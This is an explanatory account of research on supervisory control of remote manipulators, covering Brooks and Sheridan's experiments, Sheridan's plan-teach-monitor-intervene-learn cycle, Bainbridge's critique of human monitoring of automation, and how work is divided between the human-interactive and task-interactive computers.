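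Brooks had two people watch the arm follow a random path, take over when it entered a marked circle, and steer it around an imaginary wall as quickly and accurately as they could. They finished about two seconds sooner on average with the master-slave control than with a joystick, and they generally kept closer to the best path. They still wanted both controls, because a joystick avoids the problem that arises when the master and slave arms are far out of line.

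### Six jobs and four kinds of manual control

For the main experiment, Brooks and Sheridan chose six jobs that a marine arm might have to do. The operator fetched a tool from a rack and put it back by fitting its handle over two pins about 3 millimetres across. The operator also took off a nut, opened or closed a valve, and sorted thirteen scattered blocks into two buckets by size. The last job was to shovel plastic beads, which stood in for marine soil, into a bucket until it was full.

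They compared supervisory control with four kinds of manual control:

- **Switches:** each switch ran one motion of the arm, at a speed the operator chose with the dial.
- **Joystick:** the further the operator pushed it, the faster the hand moved. The control arm, locked in place, served as a second joystick for turning the hand.
- **Master-slave without force feedback:** the remote arm copied the control arm, but the operator felt nothing through it.
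- **Master-slave with force feedback:** the operator also felt the forces on the remote arm.

The operator sat behind a curtain and watched the arm on television. Half the conditions had one camera view, and the other half added a second view from a camera that could zoom, pan and tilt.

Seven people took part. Brooks was the experienced subject, with more than 200 hours of practice on remote arms. Four trained subjects had about 20 hours each, and two untrained subjects had three hours. The trained subjects could earn bonuses for speed and accuracy. Three people did each of four jobs, but only one did the valve and digging jobs, and this must have been Brooks, since he did all six.

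Everyone repeated each condition five times. Brooks and Sheridan reduced the planned 1,120 runs to 680 by leaving out those where they already knew how long the computer would take.

Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, divided the time for each job into two parts:

*T* = *t*ᵢ + *t*ₚ

Here *t*ᵢ is the time the operator takes to set up the job, for example by placing the hand on the nut, and *t*ₚ is the time the computer takes to carry it out. The value of *t*ₚ was practically the same whichever manual control the operator used for set-up. The only set-up for fetching or returning a tool was pressing a button.

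For the nut and valve tasks, the researchers calculated the supervisory control times instead of measuring them in the experiment. They timed people doing the whole task manually, noted how long they took to reach the nut or valve, and added the computer's known time for the rest of the task. For example, if an operator took 15 seconds to reach the nut and the program took 40 seconds to remove it, the researchers would count 55 seconds for supervisory control.

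### The results

The comparison came out differently for different jobs:

| Job | Supervisory control was faster than | Errors under supervisory control |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a tool | All manual controls except master-slave with force feedback | Fewer, but only slightly fewer than with master-slave |
| Returning a tool | All manual controls except master-slave with force feedback | Fewer than with all manual controls except master-slave with force feedback |
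| Removing a nut (calculated) | All manual controls except master-slave with force feedback | Fewer than with all manual controls |
| Working a valve (calculated) | All manual controls with one camera view, but only the slower ones with two | Far fewer |
| Sorting blocks | Joystick and switches only | Fewer |
| Digging | Joystick and switches only | None |

Brooks and Sheridan concluded that supervisory control improved on every form of manual control except master-slave with force feedback, which was slightly faster but more prone to errors. This overstates the advantage of supervisory control, which was also slower than a master-slave arm without force feedback at sorting and digging. Both jobs involve picking something up and dropping it in a container, which doesn't require the operator to feel much.

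Still, supervisory control was faster than switch control on every job, which mattered in practice because submersible arms such as *Alvin*'s had switches. The benefit was greatest for fetching and returning a tool, which took all six of the arm's degrees of freedom. An operator using switches had to make these motions one at a time, whereas the computer could move all the joints together.

To compare the manual controls, Brooks and Sheridan divided the time each one took by the time for master-slave control with force feedback. The ratio was higher for the joystick than for master-slave control without force feedback, and higher still for the switches. On any one job, it was roughly the same for trained and untrained people, but it varied a lot between jobs. It was lowest for the valve, which needs only a turning motion once the hand is in place, and highest for the tool jobs.

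Training did affect the ratios of manual to supervisory times. They were much higher for the untrained subjects, so beginners gained more from the computer than practised operators did.

The main errors were collisions, dropped objects and badly seated tools. They generally became more common as manual control became harder to use, but on several jobs people made fewer errors with switches than with the joystick. Brooks and Sheridan thought people took more care with switches. Each switch also moved only one joint, so an operator turning a valve couldn't push the hand sideways by accident. Supervisory control introduced one new error. When sorting blocks in quick succession, people sometimes pressed the wrong button and sent a block to the wrong bucket.

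A second camera view made people faster at removing the nut, working the valve and returning the tool, which all need precision. It made little difference to sorting and digging. People made more errors on the tool-fetching job with two views, perhaps because they had to reorient themselves whenever they looked from one screen to the other.

A person could beat the computer because it needed time to convert positions, calculate paths and check forces, and its movements were more rigid. People adapted as they went along and combined several motions into one. Brooks and Sheridan pointed out that the computer could in principle copy a person's fastest movement and be at least as quick. A faster computer and better programs would therefore have narrowed the gap, and the laboratory was already buying a new machine.

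### How much weight the results can bear

The samples were very small. Brooks, who designed the system, was in every average, and on the tool and nut jobs the only other person in the main averages was a trained subject. The charts showed the untrained subjects separately. Including Brooks was a risk, since he knew how the programs worked and presumably hoped they would do well. But he was also very good at manual control, and the larger gains among the untrained subjects suggest that a more typical group might have benefited more than he did.

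The error counts are weaker evidence than the times. On the tool and nut jobs, the averages were below one error per run. Each bar on the charts represents ten runs, so a difference of 0.1 between averages is a single error. Brooks and Sheridan thought the small difference between supervisory and master-slave control on the tool-fetching job was probably not statistically meaningful.

For the nut and the valve, the method also guaranteed that supervisory control would show no more errors than manual control. Brooks and Sheridan counted the collisions that people had while moving the hand into place under manual control, and took these as the errors to expect under supervisory control. They left out collisions during the turning and pulling because the computer would do that part. The calculated times may also slightly favor supervisory control, because an operator turning a nut manually can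 correct a crooked grip along the way, while an operator setting up the program has to line the hand up properly at the start.

The times also leave out the work of writing the programs. If a program takes ten minutes to write and saves 20 seconds per run, it has to run 30 times before it saves any time overall. A general program for removing nuts could easily run that often, but a program for a one-off job might not.

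Sheridan and Verplank had suggested that manual control would be faster for simple tasks and that supervisory control, even including programming time, would be faster beyond some level of complexity. Brooks and Sheridan couldn't confirm or refute this because they had no independent measure of complexity. They tried to infer it from how long each job took manually, but this ranked the nut and the valve in one order with the joystick and in the opposite order with switches, although the jobs were the same.

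Brooks and Sheridan had also intended to test signal delay and slow pictures, but these conditions weren't ready in time. They argued that the experiment was therefore a worst case for supervisory control. This is reasonable because, as Hill and Bliss had found, a delay makes the operator wait during manual turning and pulling but doesn't slow a program that runs at the arm's end of the link.

Some of the missing work soon followed. Doelling (1981), in *Progress in Underwater Telemanipulator Research*, described an experiment at MIT in which people did peg and nut tasks over a video link of only 10,000 or 20,000 bits per second, about a thousandth of what an ordinary television picture took. The operators could choose between more frequent pictures, sharper ones and more shades of grey. They completed the tasks, choosing different settings for different ones. The experiment shows that manual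 control was possible over a link about as narrow as an acoustic one, but not how much supervisory control would have helped.

Brooks and Sheridan noticed another possible benefit by accident. During the manual runs, people complained of boredom and fatigue, so the experimenters gave them rests. During the supervisory runs nobody complained, and the experimenters ran them one after another without thinking about it. They hadn't measured fatigue, but McCandlish's subjects also found the automatic routines less of a strain, even when the routines saved no time. The extra rests, if anything, helped manual control in the comparison.

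All this took place in a laboratory, with an arm that operated in air from a fixed base. Doelling reported that by 1981 the Navy was mounting a new arm on its free-swimming test vehicle. The engineers' most important requirement was that the arm be suitable for supervisory control. It could lift only about 2.7 kilograms, and it had five degrees of freedom because a sixth would have made it too heavy and complicated.

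### When the target moves

A taught program depends on the nut staying where the operator found it. At sea, a current can push the vehicle away from the nut while the arm is working. A person using a master-slave arm can follow the movement, but has to do the job at the same time. Brooks and Sheridan had worked out the mathematics for running a program on a moving object, but they hadn't tried it.

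Tani (1980), in *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation with Compensation for Moving Target*, tested a simpler form of help. The operator still guided the arm manually, and the computer added the object's movement to the operator's commands. If the object drifted 5 centimetres to the left, the remote arm moved with it, while the control arm stayed where it was. The computer also subtracted the object's movement from the signals going back to the control arm, so the object seemed to the operator to be standing still.

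Tani put the objects on a motorised table that moved in three directions, by up to about 18 centimetres either way horizontally and 2 centimetres vertically, with periods of 5 to 18.5 seconds. People did each task with the table still, with the table moving and the computer compensating, and with the table moving and no compensation.

In the first task, three people moved a peg around a ring of seven holes. Compensation reduced their average times from 57 to 33 seconds, from 32 to 24 and from 34 to 24, or by between 26% and 41%. They were still about 29% slower than with the table stationary. In another task, people traced a rectangle with a marker pen. Compensation reduced their largest errors by about 60%, but these were still about twice as big as with the table stationary.

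Compensation made no clear difference for the two people who turned a valve. Tani suggested that once the remote hand gripped the valve firmly, the valve carried the hand with it, so the operator had little need to follow the motion. He also found the valve task awkward even when the table was still, and thought the results might be different if the operator only positioned the hand and the computer did the turning, as in Brooks's program.

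Tani's computer had an advantage it would not have at sea. It was driving the table, so it had exact data on the object's motion and could aim the arm about a tenth of a second ahead to make up for the arm's delay in responding. A real vehicle would have to measure the movement and predict it. Brooks and Sheridan had proposed measuring it with a second arm, which would hold on to the object and report its position while the first arm did the work.

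## What does a human supervisor do?

A human supervisor plans the work, teaches the computer to do it, monitors the computer while it works, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the result. Sheridan settled on these five functions in the 1980s. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) treated them as a cycle common to every kind of supervisory control, from remote-controlled mechanical arms to power stations. The report came out of a two-day workshop of nine specialists in Florida in February 1983.

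To see what the functions involve, suppose an oil company wants to know whether a weld on one of its platforms has cracked. The weld is 80 metres below the surface, runs around a steel brace 50 centimetres thick, and is covered in barnacles. A ship lowers a vehicle on a cable. The vehicle carries cameras, an arm, and a rack with a brush and a probe for detecting cracks. The operator on the ship has a control system like SUPERMAN.

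### Planning

The operator first divides the job into subgoals and decides which to give to the computer. The weld is about 157 centimetres long, and the arm can reach only the near half from one position. The operator therefore plans to clean and scan about 79 centimetres, move the vehicle to the other side of the brace and do the rest. If the brush cleans a strip 10 centimetres wide, each half needs eight strips. The computer can fetch the brush, because the rack is always in the same place on the vehicle, and it can scrub once the brush is in position. The operator will steer the vehicle and judge whether the metal is clean.

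Sheridan and Hennessy's report drew on the work of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who described control tasks as layers of goals and means. Each decision has its reason one layer up and the resources for carrying it out one layer down. In the weld inspection, the operator scrubs the weld to scan it, and scans it to find cracks. If the brush breaks, the operator can go up a layer and consider whether another tool would get the weld clean enough for the probe, which a computer instructed only to scrub can't do.

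During planning, the operator mostly asks the computer questions. In the MIT group's 1978 description, the operator might look something up in the computer's memory or try out an action on a model. The computer returns the stored information or the result of the trial without moving anything on the sea floor.

Plans go wrong when they rest on a false assumption, such as that the arm can reach the top of the brace. SUPERMAN checked whether the arm could reach every position in a program, but only when the operator pressed the button to run it. By then the vehicle might already be in the wrong place.

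Sheridan proposed a planning simulator that would let the operator test commands before sending them to the real machine. The operator would try them on a computer model of the vehicle and arm, watch the result, and try again until it looked right. A predictor display instead shows the expected result of commands already on their way. Sheridan also wanted the model to follow the real machine's movements, so that every trial would start from the current situation. In the late 1980s, computers were barely fast enough to simulate a vehicle, an arm, a hand and an object together in real time.

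### Teaching

Next, the operator has to describe the work in a form the computer can use. With the brush on the weld, the operator presses the button for a relative program, moves the arm through one stroke while the computer records it, and adds a command to repeat the stroke three times. The operator can then place the brush at the start of any strip and press a single button.

This lesson contains two kinds of command. The MIT group called the recorded stroke an analogic command because the operator's movement has the same shape as the movement it stands for. The command to repeat is symbolic, like a typed word or a labelled button. Sheridan later pointed out that people also mix the two when they teach each other a craft, showing a movement and explaining when to use it. A remote robot needs a lot of showing because it usually starts with little or no information about which objects are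 where. The operator may have to touch each object with the robot's hand or point to it with a laser.

During teaching, the computer mostly confirms the operator's input. SUPERMAN beeped at each key press, listed the program on the screen and rejected keys pressed in an impossible order. These checks could not catch an instruction that was valid but wrong. The computer treated every program as absolute unless the operator first pressed a key to make it relative. If the operator in the inspection job forgets that key, the program will still work on the first strip. When it is run for the second strip, the arm will go back to where the operator taught it and scrub the first strip again.

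The operator can catch such mistakes in a line-by-line trial. SUPERMAN let the operator lower the arm's maximum speed during the trial to have more time to stop a bad movement.

### Monitoring

Once the program is running, the operator has to judge whether it is going well enough to continue. The computer sends back pictures, force readings and its place in the program. SUPERMAN marked that place on the screen with a pair of moving arrowheads.

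Sheridan and Hennessy counted small adjustments as part of monitoring, as long as the automatic control continued. SUPERMAN made such adjustments convenient. When a program reached a "go to" command, it jumped to a preset place unless the operator had pressed the number of a different one. The operator could thus send the brush back for three more strokes where the barnacles were thick, without stopping the program.

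Sheridan gave three reasons why faults can be hard to notice. The faulty part may not be in use, so a probe with a flooded connector shows no sign of trouble while it is in the rack. The symptom may appear far from its cause, as when weak scrubbing suggests a worn brush but the hydraulic pressure is falling. The operator may also have too much to watch.

A computer can help by comparing the readings with a model of how the machine normally behaves. It can also combine several imperfect measurements into one estimate, with a probability for each possible value. But in research Sheridan reported, people couldn't take in this much information and tended to remember the average and ignore the spread. This can be dangerous. If the brush is probably 2 centimetres from a cable, but could be anywhere from 0 to 4, an operator who remembers only the 2 will think there is room to spare.

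### Intervening

Suppose the brush catches on something on the fifth strip and the force rises. SUPERMAN checked the force on every joint while the computer was in control. If the force went too high, the computer sounded a series of rapid beeps, flashed a warning and backed the arm away until the load came off. It then waited for the operator to decide what to do.

The operator could press one button to continue from the same place or another to return to manual control. If a strand of weed caught the brush, the program can probably continue. If a steel bracket caught it, the brush will catch again, so the operator needs to take over and steer around the bracket.

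Sheridan and Hennessy defined intervening as breaking into the automatic loop. A supervisor may intervene to stop one task and start another, to deal with an emergency manually, or to make repairs. Their simplest example was a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button as the doors begin to close.

SUPERMAN's operator could also stop the program or take over before the computer raised an alarm, and a red panic button cut the power to the arm and its electronics.

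An operator can intervene too late, intervene unnecessarily, or intervene at the right moment but make the wrong movement. Wrong movements are a particular risk with a master-slave arm, because the two arms are out of line when the operator takes over. Brooks and Sheridan described geometric cross coupling, in which a push in one direction can make the remote hand move in another because the joints of the two arms are at different angles.

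SUPERMAN therefore had to bring the arms back into line gradually, because too quick a shift in their relationship would confuse the operator more than the original difference had. If it moved them too slowly, though, the difference would last for the whole emergency. Brooks found a suitable rate by experiment and let the operator speed up the realignment with the stop button.

### Learning

By the time the near half of the weld is finished, the operator knows several things that were not in the original plan. There is a bracket above the fifth strip. Each strip took four minutes rather than the expected two. The vehicle drifted whenever the current picked up, and slack water between tides lasts only about 30 minutes.

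The operator therefore has to change the plan for the far half. Its eight strips will take four minutes each instead of two, for a total of 32 minutes instead of 16, which is too long for one period of slack water. The operator decides to clean the part most likely to crack and leave the rest for the next tide. The far side may have a matching bracket, so the operator will look for it before starting and teach the computer a shorter stroke if it is there.

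The supervisor can put some lessons directly into the computer's programs. SUPERMAN had an "adapt" command that replaced a taught position with the arm's actual one. If something had knocked the tool rack sideways, the operator could use the command to correct the program permanently. Brooks and Sheridan advised operators to use it with discretion. If the operator stored a position slightly off the handle, the arm would miss on every later run.

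People also forget, and they can draw the wrong conclusion from one bad day. Sheridan and Hennessy suggested that the computer keep a history of its operation so that operators could look up what had happened and when, including on other operators' shifts. The operator could then run the model to see what would have happened under a different plan.

The operator also learns how far to trust the computer. Sheridan and Hennessy emphasised that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. An operator who trusts the computer too little spends time checking its work, as McCandlish's subjects did, and may eventually prefer to do the job without it. Operators can also trust it too much. In a 1982 MIT thesis that Sheridan and Hennessy cited, fairly inexperienced operators sometimes gave a task to a computer despite ready evidence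 that they could do it better and faster themselves.

### How the list reached five

*Toward a General Model of Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1976) describes the earliest version of the supervisor's role, which had only two activities. The supervisor divides attention among various displays and occasionally gives the computer a new program.

By 1978, the MIT group gave the supervisor four roles: planning, ordering the machine to act, monitoring and intervening. A year later, Brooks and Sheridan listed planning, teaching, monitoring, correcting and trusting. Neither list included learning. "Teaching" was a good word for what SUPERMAN's operators did, since they demonstrated many of the movements.

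By 1984 the list included learning. Sheridan and Hennessy gave the five steps as plan, instruct, monitor, intervene and learn, and credited them to a long chapter Sheridan published that year on the supervisory control of manipulators, vehicles and industrial processes. Sheridan's 1992 book kept the five steps but replaced "instruct" with "teach". The four roles of 1978 describe how a person gets through one job. Adding learning made the list a cycle in which each job affects the next.

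*Automation*, an undated essay by Sheridan for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, also gives a version with six functions, which calls the second function "programming" and separates diagnosing from intervening. This separation is useful because diagnosis and intervention take different skills and can fail separately. In the inspection job, an operator might be able to steer around a bracket but fail to realise that there is one.

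### Sharing and trading control

The MIT group's 1978 list of four roles came with a figure that connected the roles to the ways a person and a computer can work together. The figure began with commanding, observing and imagining, three things the person does that can each be analogic or symbolic. A camera picture of the brush is an analogic display, and a force reading of 120 is a symbolic one. An operator can imagine the arm's path as a picture or work it out in words and numbers.

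These activities make up the four roles. The operator gives commands in all of them: to get information while planning, to make the machine act, to adjust the computer while monitoring, and to take direct control when intervening. The operator also observes displays while planning and monitoring.

The figure then divided the work between person and computer in two ways. Under sharing, they work on the same task at the same time. Under trading, the person hands a task over completely, and an intervention means that the computer hands it back. Each arrangement gives the computer two possible roles:

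| Arrangement | Computer's role | Meaning | Example in the weld inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Relieve | Make the person's work easier | The computer keeps the probe square to the metal while the operator moves it along the weld |
| Sharing | Extend | Take the person's performance beyond its usual limits | The computer makes the probe move 1 millimetre for every centimetre the operator's hand moves |
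| Trading | Back up | Be ready to take over if the person fails | The computer pulls the arm back if the operator is about to hit the brace |
| Trading | Replace | Do the task instead of the person | The computer fetches the brush |

One job can involve several of these. Tani's motion compensation was sharing, because the operator guided the arm while the computer followed the moving object. In Brooks's nut-removal program, the operator traded control with the computer by pressing a button, then did nothing to the arm until he got control back.

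Brooks and Sheridan gave another example of sharing, in which the computer keeps a container level while the operator moves it, so that the liquid inside doesn't spill. They counted an emergency takeover as trading, whether the person or the computer took over.

The figure is not based on measurements or mathematics, and the group acknowledged that they had no quantitative theory for it. They found it useful for thinking through the kinds of help a computer could give. It also showed them the value of giving SUPERMAN's operator both symbolic controls (a keyboard and labelled buttons) and analogic ones (a control arm and joystick).

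In the figure, the computer backs up the person. Most supervisory control also relies on the person to watch the computer and take over if it fails. By the early 1980s, some researchers doubted that people could do this reliably.

### Can people monitor for long and then step in?

The best-known criticism is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper mainly covers chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft. Designers in these industries often regarded operators as unreliable and tried to replace them with automation. But they left operators the tasks they could not automate, which usually meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

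People are bad at watching for things that hardly ever happen. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's studies of vigilance, published in 1950, as showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch on an almost unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Automatic alarms therefore have to detect abnormal conditions, but then somebody has to notice if an alarm stops working. Some plants had operators log readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

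Bainbridge also had a more fundamental objection, that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task." A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person can, using more information and more exact criteria. For the same reasons, a person can't check those decisions as the computer makes them. An operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

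Taking over is also difficult because physical skills decline without use. An experienced process operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly, with very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Years of monitoring can turn an experienced operator back into an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the plant also fades when people don't use it.

Even a highly skilled operator needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to take over suddenly gets no such preparation. The takeover will probably come when something unusual has gone wrong, and the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

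The experiments that Bainbridge reviewed had more mixed results. Arye Ephrath reported one in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer gave them extra work. In another study, Ephrath and Laurence Young found that people controlled a single process better manually, but did better with an autopilot in the more complicated setting of a cockpit simulator. Gunnar Johannsen and William Rouse found that an autopilot's effect on pilots' planning depended on the type of problem. In abnormal outside conditions, pilots using the autopilot reported planning less deeply, perhaps because it was handling the conditions for them. When the aircraft itself had an emergency, they planned more, perhaps because they didn't also have to fly it.

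So automation can leave a person better able to deal with a problem, at least when there is a lot to do. These results don't resolve Bainbridge's concern that skills fade over years, because none of the studies, as she described them, followed operators for that long.

Her argument applies less strongly to an arm like SUPERMAN's than to a chemical plant. In the inspection job, the operator places the brush by hand before every strip, and so practises driving the arm regularly and never watches idly for long. The operator can also judge the computer's work easily by seeing whether the barnacles have gone. And an arm can usually stop without much harm. Bainbridge thought that a system should shut itself down automatically where a shutdown is simple and cheap.

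This would change if the programs became much longer. Brooks and Sheridan imagined a ship dropping a fleet of vehicles overboard, connecting them to their tasks and leaving them to work. Each vehicle would call the operator only when it needed new instructions or was in trouble. An operator who had watched such a fleet for a year would be in much the same position as Bainbridge's plant operators.

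The two subjects in Brooks's takeover experiment knew in advance where they would have to take over, so they could prepare. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well an operator would handle an unexpected fault after hours of watching.

Supervisory control researchers accepted much of this criticism. Sheridan and Hennessy's report lists an earlier version of Bainbridge's paper among its references. The unsolved design problems in the report included how operators could keep the manual skills they would need if the automatic control failed, and how they could keep an accurate understanding of a system when the computer did most of the work.

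The workshop participants still wanted a human supervisor for unusual situations. Nobody could describe the goals and behaviour of a complex plant precisely enough for a computer to find the best response in those situations, and the participants thought people were far better at finding one. They gave the example of a nuclear power station, where electronic systems start the response to an extreme fault, such as by inserting the rods that stop the reaction. The operators then carry out the next steps, and they also handle less threatening faults.

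Bainbridge recommended much the same division. If a failure can become dangerous within seconds, a reliable automatic system has to respond to it. If nobody can build such a system and the consequences of the failure would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. If operators have several minutes, they can work out what is happening. For failures in between, they can gain time with responses they have practised repeatedly on a realistic simulator.

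Bainbridge also suggested letting operators control the process manually for a short time in each shift, and designing automatic systems so that their failures are obvious. An automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If hydraulic pressure were slowly falling on the inspection vehicle, the computer might keep opening the valve further so that the brush pressed just as hard. The scrubbing would look normal until the valve was fully open. If the computer reported the unusual valve setting as well as the brush force, the operator could notice the fault sooner. All this costs money, and she thought that the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely get any practice.

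Drivers of partly automated cars later took on the same role, with much less training. The computer steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) compared systems from seven manufacturers as they stood in about 2017. Most used the steering to assess whether the driver was paying attention, for example by sensing hands on the wheel. Only Cadillac's used a camera to monitor the driver. Like filling in a log, keeping a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention, because people can do it while distracted.

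Most of the systems also reacted only after the driver had stopped responding. Tesla's had the most stages of warning. Cabrall and colleagues estimated from owners' videos that about 30 seconds passed between the first message and when the car withdrew automatic steering for the rest of the drive and began to slow down. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car covers more than 800 metres in that time.

Cabrall and colleagues then surveyed influential research on automation, including work outside driving, for ways to keep supervisors engaged. About 70% or more of the studies recommended supporting the supervisor's understanding of the system, and a similar share recommended making better use of information from the task and its surroundings. Around half recommended training, selection or rewards, and around half recommended limiting how long or how widely the automation operates. Fewer than about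 20% suggested changing how the supervisor experiences the role, for example by making it feel more like shared control.

These figures count what researchers recommended and don't measure whether it worked. Fewer than about 5% of the studies recommended avoiding sustained human supervision altogether, even though in a car this would only mean leaving out the level of automation that needs a driver to watch it.

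## How is the work divided between the two computers?

The human-interactive computer, on the operator's side, does the work that involves the person, such as interpreting commands, testing plans and displaying results, while the task-interactive computer, on the machine's side, does the work that has to happen quickly. Sheridan (1984) drew the whole chain in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*. The person works with the human-interactive computer, which sends instructions over a communication link to the task-interactive computer. That computer runs the machine, which acts on the task, and information about the results returns along the same chain.

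### Why there are two

Sheridan's main reason for having two computers was that the link between the control station and the machine may carry little information or delay every signal. This can happen because the machine is far away or because one control station has to divide its time among several machines. Some of the computing therefore has to be done at each end of the link.

In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, Sheridan treated the split into two computers as a distinct stage in the development of remote-controlled robots. In the stage before it, a single computer answers the operator's questions and runs the machine. In the next stage, distance and a communication channel separate these two functions. In the last stage, one person supervises several machines, each with its own task-interactive computer. SUPERMAN was still at the single-computer stage because one minicomputer,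 in the same laboratory as the arm, did both jobs.

The two jobs also need different kinds of computer. An operator can wait a second or two for an answer, but wants it in words or pictures. A motor controller has no use for words or pictures, but a delay of a second could wreck the arm. The division looks roughly like this:

| | Human-interactive computer | Task-interactive computer |
|---|---|---|
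| Stores | A model of the machine and its surroundings, the library of programs, a history of past work | The programs in use, the force and position limits, the latest sensor readings |
| Decides | What a command means, whether a plan looks feasible, what to display | How to move each joint, whether a step has succeeded, when to stop |
| Sends to the other computer | Goals, limits, and instructions for problems that the operator can foresee | Progress, difficulties and, on request, raw sensor readings |

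Sheridan divided the human-interactive computer again, into one part that passes on commands and coordinates the machines and another that only gives advice. He compared the two parts to the command staff and the research staff of an organisation. He admitted that they can't be fully separated, because both need the same sensor information.

In normal operation, the supervisor doesn't deal directly with the task-interactive computer, as *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) points out in applying Sheridan's scheme to air defence for the US Army. All the supervisor's information about the task therefore passes through both computers.

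### One instruction down, one failure report up

Suppose the operator of an undersea arm wants to give the instruction "remove that nut". The operator first indicates which nut by placing the arm's open hand on it, as in Brooks's system, and then presses the button for the nut-removal program.

The human-interactive computer looks up the program and its settings. It uses its model to check that the arm has room to turn, then displays the program name, grip force and force limit it is about to send. The operator notices that the limit is still set for a smaller nut, raises it and confirms.

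In a keynote talk printed in Parker and Weisbin's *1988 Workshop on Human-Machine Symbiotic Systems Proceedings*, Sheridan treats every command as a dialogue. The person expresses an intention, and the computer displays its interpretation so that the person can correct it.

The human-interactive computer now sends a short coded command to run program 7 within the limits it specifies, and to hold still and report if the program fails three times. The task-interactive computer confirms receipt, works out the movements from the hand's position on the nut, as SUPERMAN did, and drives the motors.

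This time the nut has rusted onto its bolt. The hand starts to turn, the twisting force reaches the limit after a few degrees, and the task-interactive computer stops the motors. It releases the nut, grips it again and tries twice more, with the same result. It sends a message up the link only after the third failure. The message lists where program 7 stopped (during the turn), why (the force reached its limit on all three attempts), and the arm's current state (holding still with its jaws open).

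On the ship, the human-interactive computer turns the message into a display. It highlights the line where the program stopped, requests a new picture, and finds in its history that two other nuts on the same structure came loose at a higher limit. It lists options such as raising the limit, fetching a different tool, or returning control to the operator. The operator sees rust in the picture and chooses to fetch a different tool.

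Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that, in general, goals and specifications move down through the levels while resources and limitations come up from the bottom.

Sheridan's keynote describes several kinds of command that an operator can give the remote computer. The operator can demonstrate a whole movement or list its points one by one, which leaves the computer little to work out. The operator can also give only a few points along the way, as an air traffic controller does for a pilot, and let the computer find the route between them. The most demanding kind of command, such as "Remove that nut", gives the computer a goal and some constraints, and it has to find all the movements itself.

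### Three loops

The nut job contains three feedback loops, one inside another. For a fairly slow arm, reasonable figures for one trip around each are:

| Loop | What happens in it | Time for one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors to motors | The task-interactive computer compares force and position with their commanded values and adjusts the motors | About a hundredth of a second |
| Subgoals | The task-interactive computer checks whether the last half turn freed the nut, and continues or starts again | Several seconds |
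| Through the person | The operator reads the report and chooses the next instruction | Half a minute to several minutes |

Each loop sets the targets for the loop inside it. The operator sets the goal of freeing a nut, the subgoal loop divides this into a series of half turns and pulls, and the fastest loop makes the motors carry them out. Each loop also saves the one outside it much work. If the fastest loop runs a hundred times a second for 40 seconds, it makes 4,000 corrections, while the operator receives one message.

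How fast the innermost loop must be depends on what the hand might touch. Suppose the hand is moving at 50 millimetres per second when it meets a steel bracket. The arm and bracket together are stiff enough that each millimetre of further movement adds 10 newtons of force, and anything above 50 newtons may bend the fingers. The time available to stop is

*t* = *F* / (*k* × *v*)

where *F* is the force limit, *k* is the stiffness and *v* is the speed. Here that is 50 / (10 × 50), or a tenth of a second.

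A task-interactive computer that checks the force every hundredth of a second detects the contact when the force is about 5 newtons, and has most of the tenth of a second left to stop the arm. A computer on a ship 1,500 metres above can't stop it in time, because sound takes one second to carry the force reading up and another to carry the stop command down. By then, the hand would have pushed 100 millimetres into the bracket and the force would be 1,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 100-kilogram person. In practice, something would have broken or the vehicle would have moved first.

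A faster computer on the ship wouldn't help, since the two-second delay is all signal travel time. The arm could move more slowly, but to keep within 50 newtons it would have to approach at 2.5 millimetres per second, and a 30-centimetre movement would take two minutes instead of six seconds. A long delay can also make a control loop unstable, as happened when operators tried to steer continuously. The loop through the person can tolerate the delay only because the inner loops keep the arm safe in the meantime.

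### What the link has to carry

The arrangement also reduces traffic on the link. Suppose removing the nut takes 40 seconds. Under manual control, the ship sends a position for each of the arm's six degrees of freedom and for the grip, 20 times a second. At 12 bits per number, that is

7 × 12 × 20 = 1,680 bits per second

or 67,200 bits for the whole job. An instruction to run a stored program might need 64 bits, including the limits and a code for detecting transmission errors. The commands therefore shrink by a factor of about a thousand. The same happens to force readings on the way up, if one 64-bit report replaces them all.

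But pictures need many more bits than either. By Verplank's figures, an acoustic link can carry five crude television images, or 400,000 bits, in 40 seconds. An operator working manually would want all five. An operator who runs the program and asks for one picture before and one after needs 160,000 bits. This cuts picture traffic by 60%, which is useful but far less than a thousandfold reduction.

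The design's savings therefore depend on how much the operator wants to see. McCandlish's subjects wanted some pictures even during the automatic routines, but they could manage with intermittent ones, so he suggested that several operators might share one visual channel. With the figures above, two arms that each needed 160,000 bits could share a link that one manually controlled arm would fill.

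### The supervisor's own loops

The supervisor's five functions also repeat at different rates. In the scheme that Sheridan and Hennessy described, monitoring is the innermost loop, in which the operator looks at the display, makes a small adjustment and looks again. Intervening is part of a slower loop because it usually leads back to teaching the computer something new. Learning is part of the slowest loop because it leads back to planning.

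In the example of the nuts, the operator might check the display every few seconds. After several rusted nuts, the operator might spend ten minutes changing the program to use more force on the second attempt. That evening, the crew might decide to send the vehicle down with a cutting tool the next day. The operator thus monitors many times under one set of instructions, and can give several sets of instructions under one plan.

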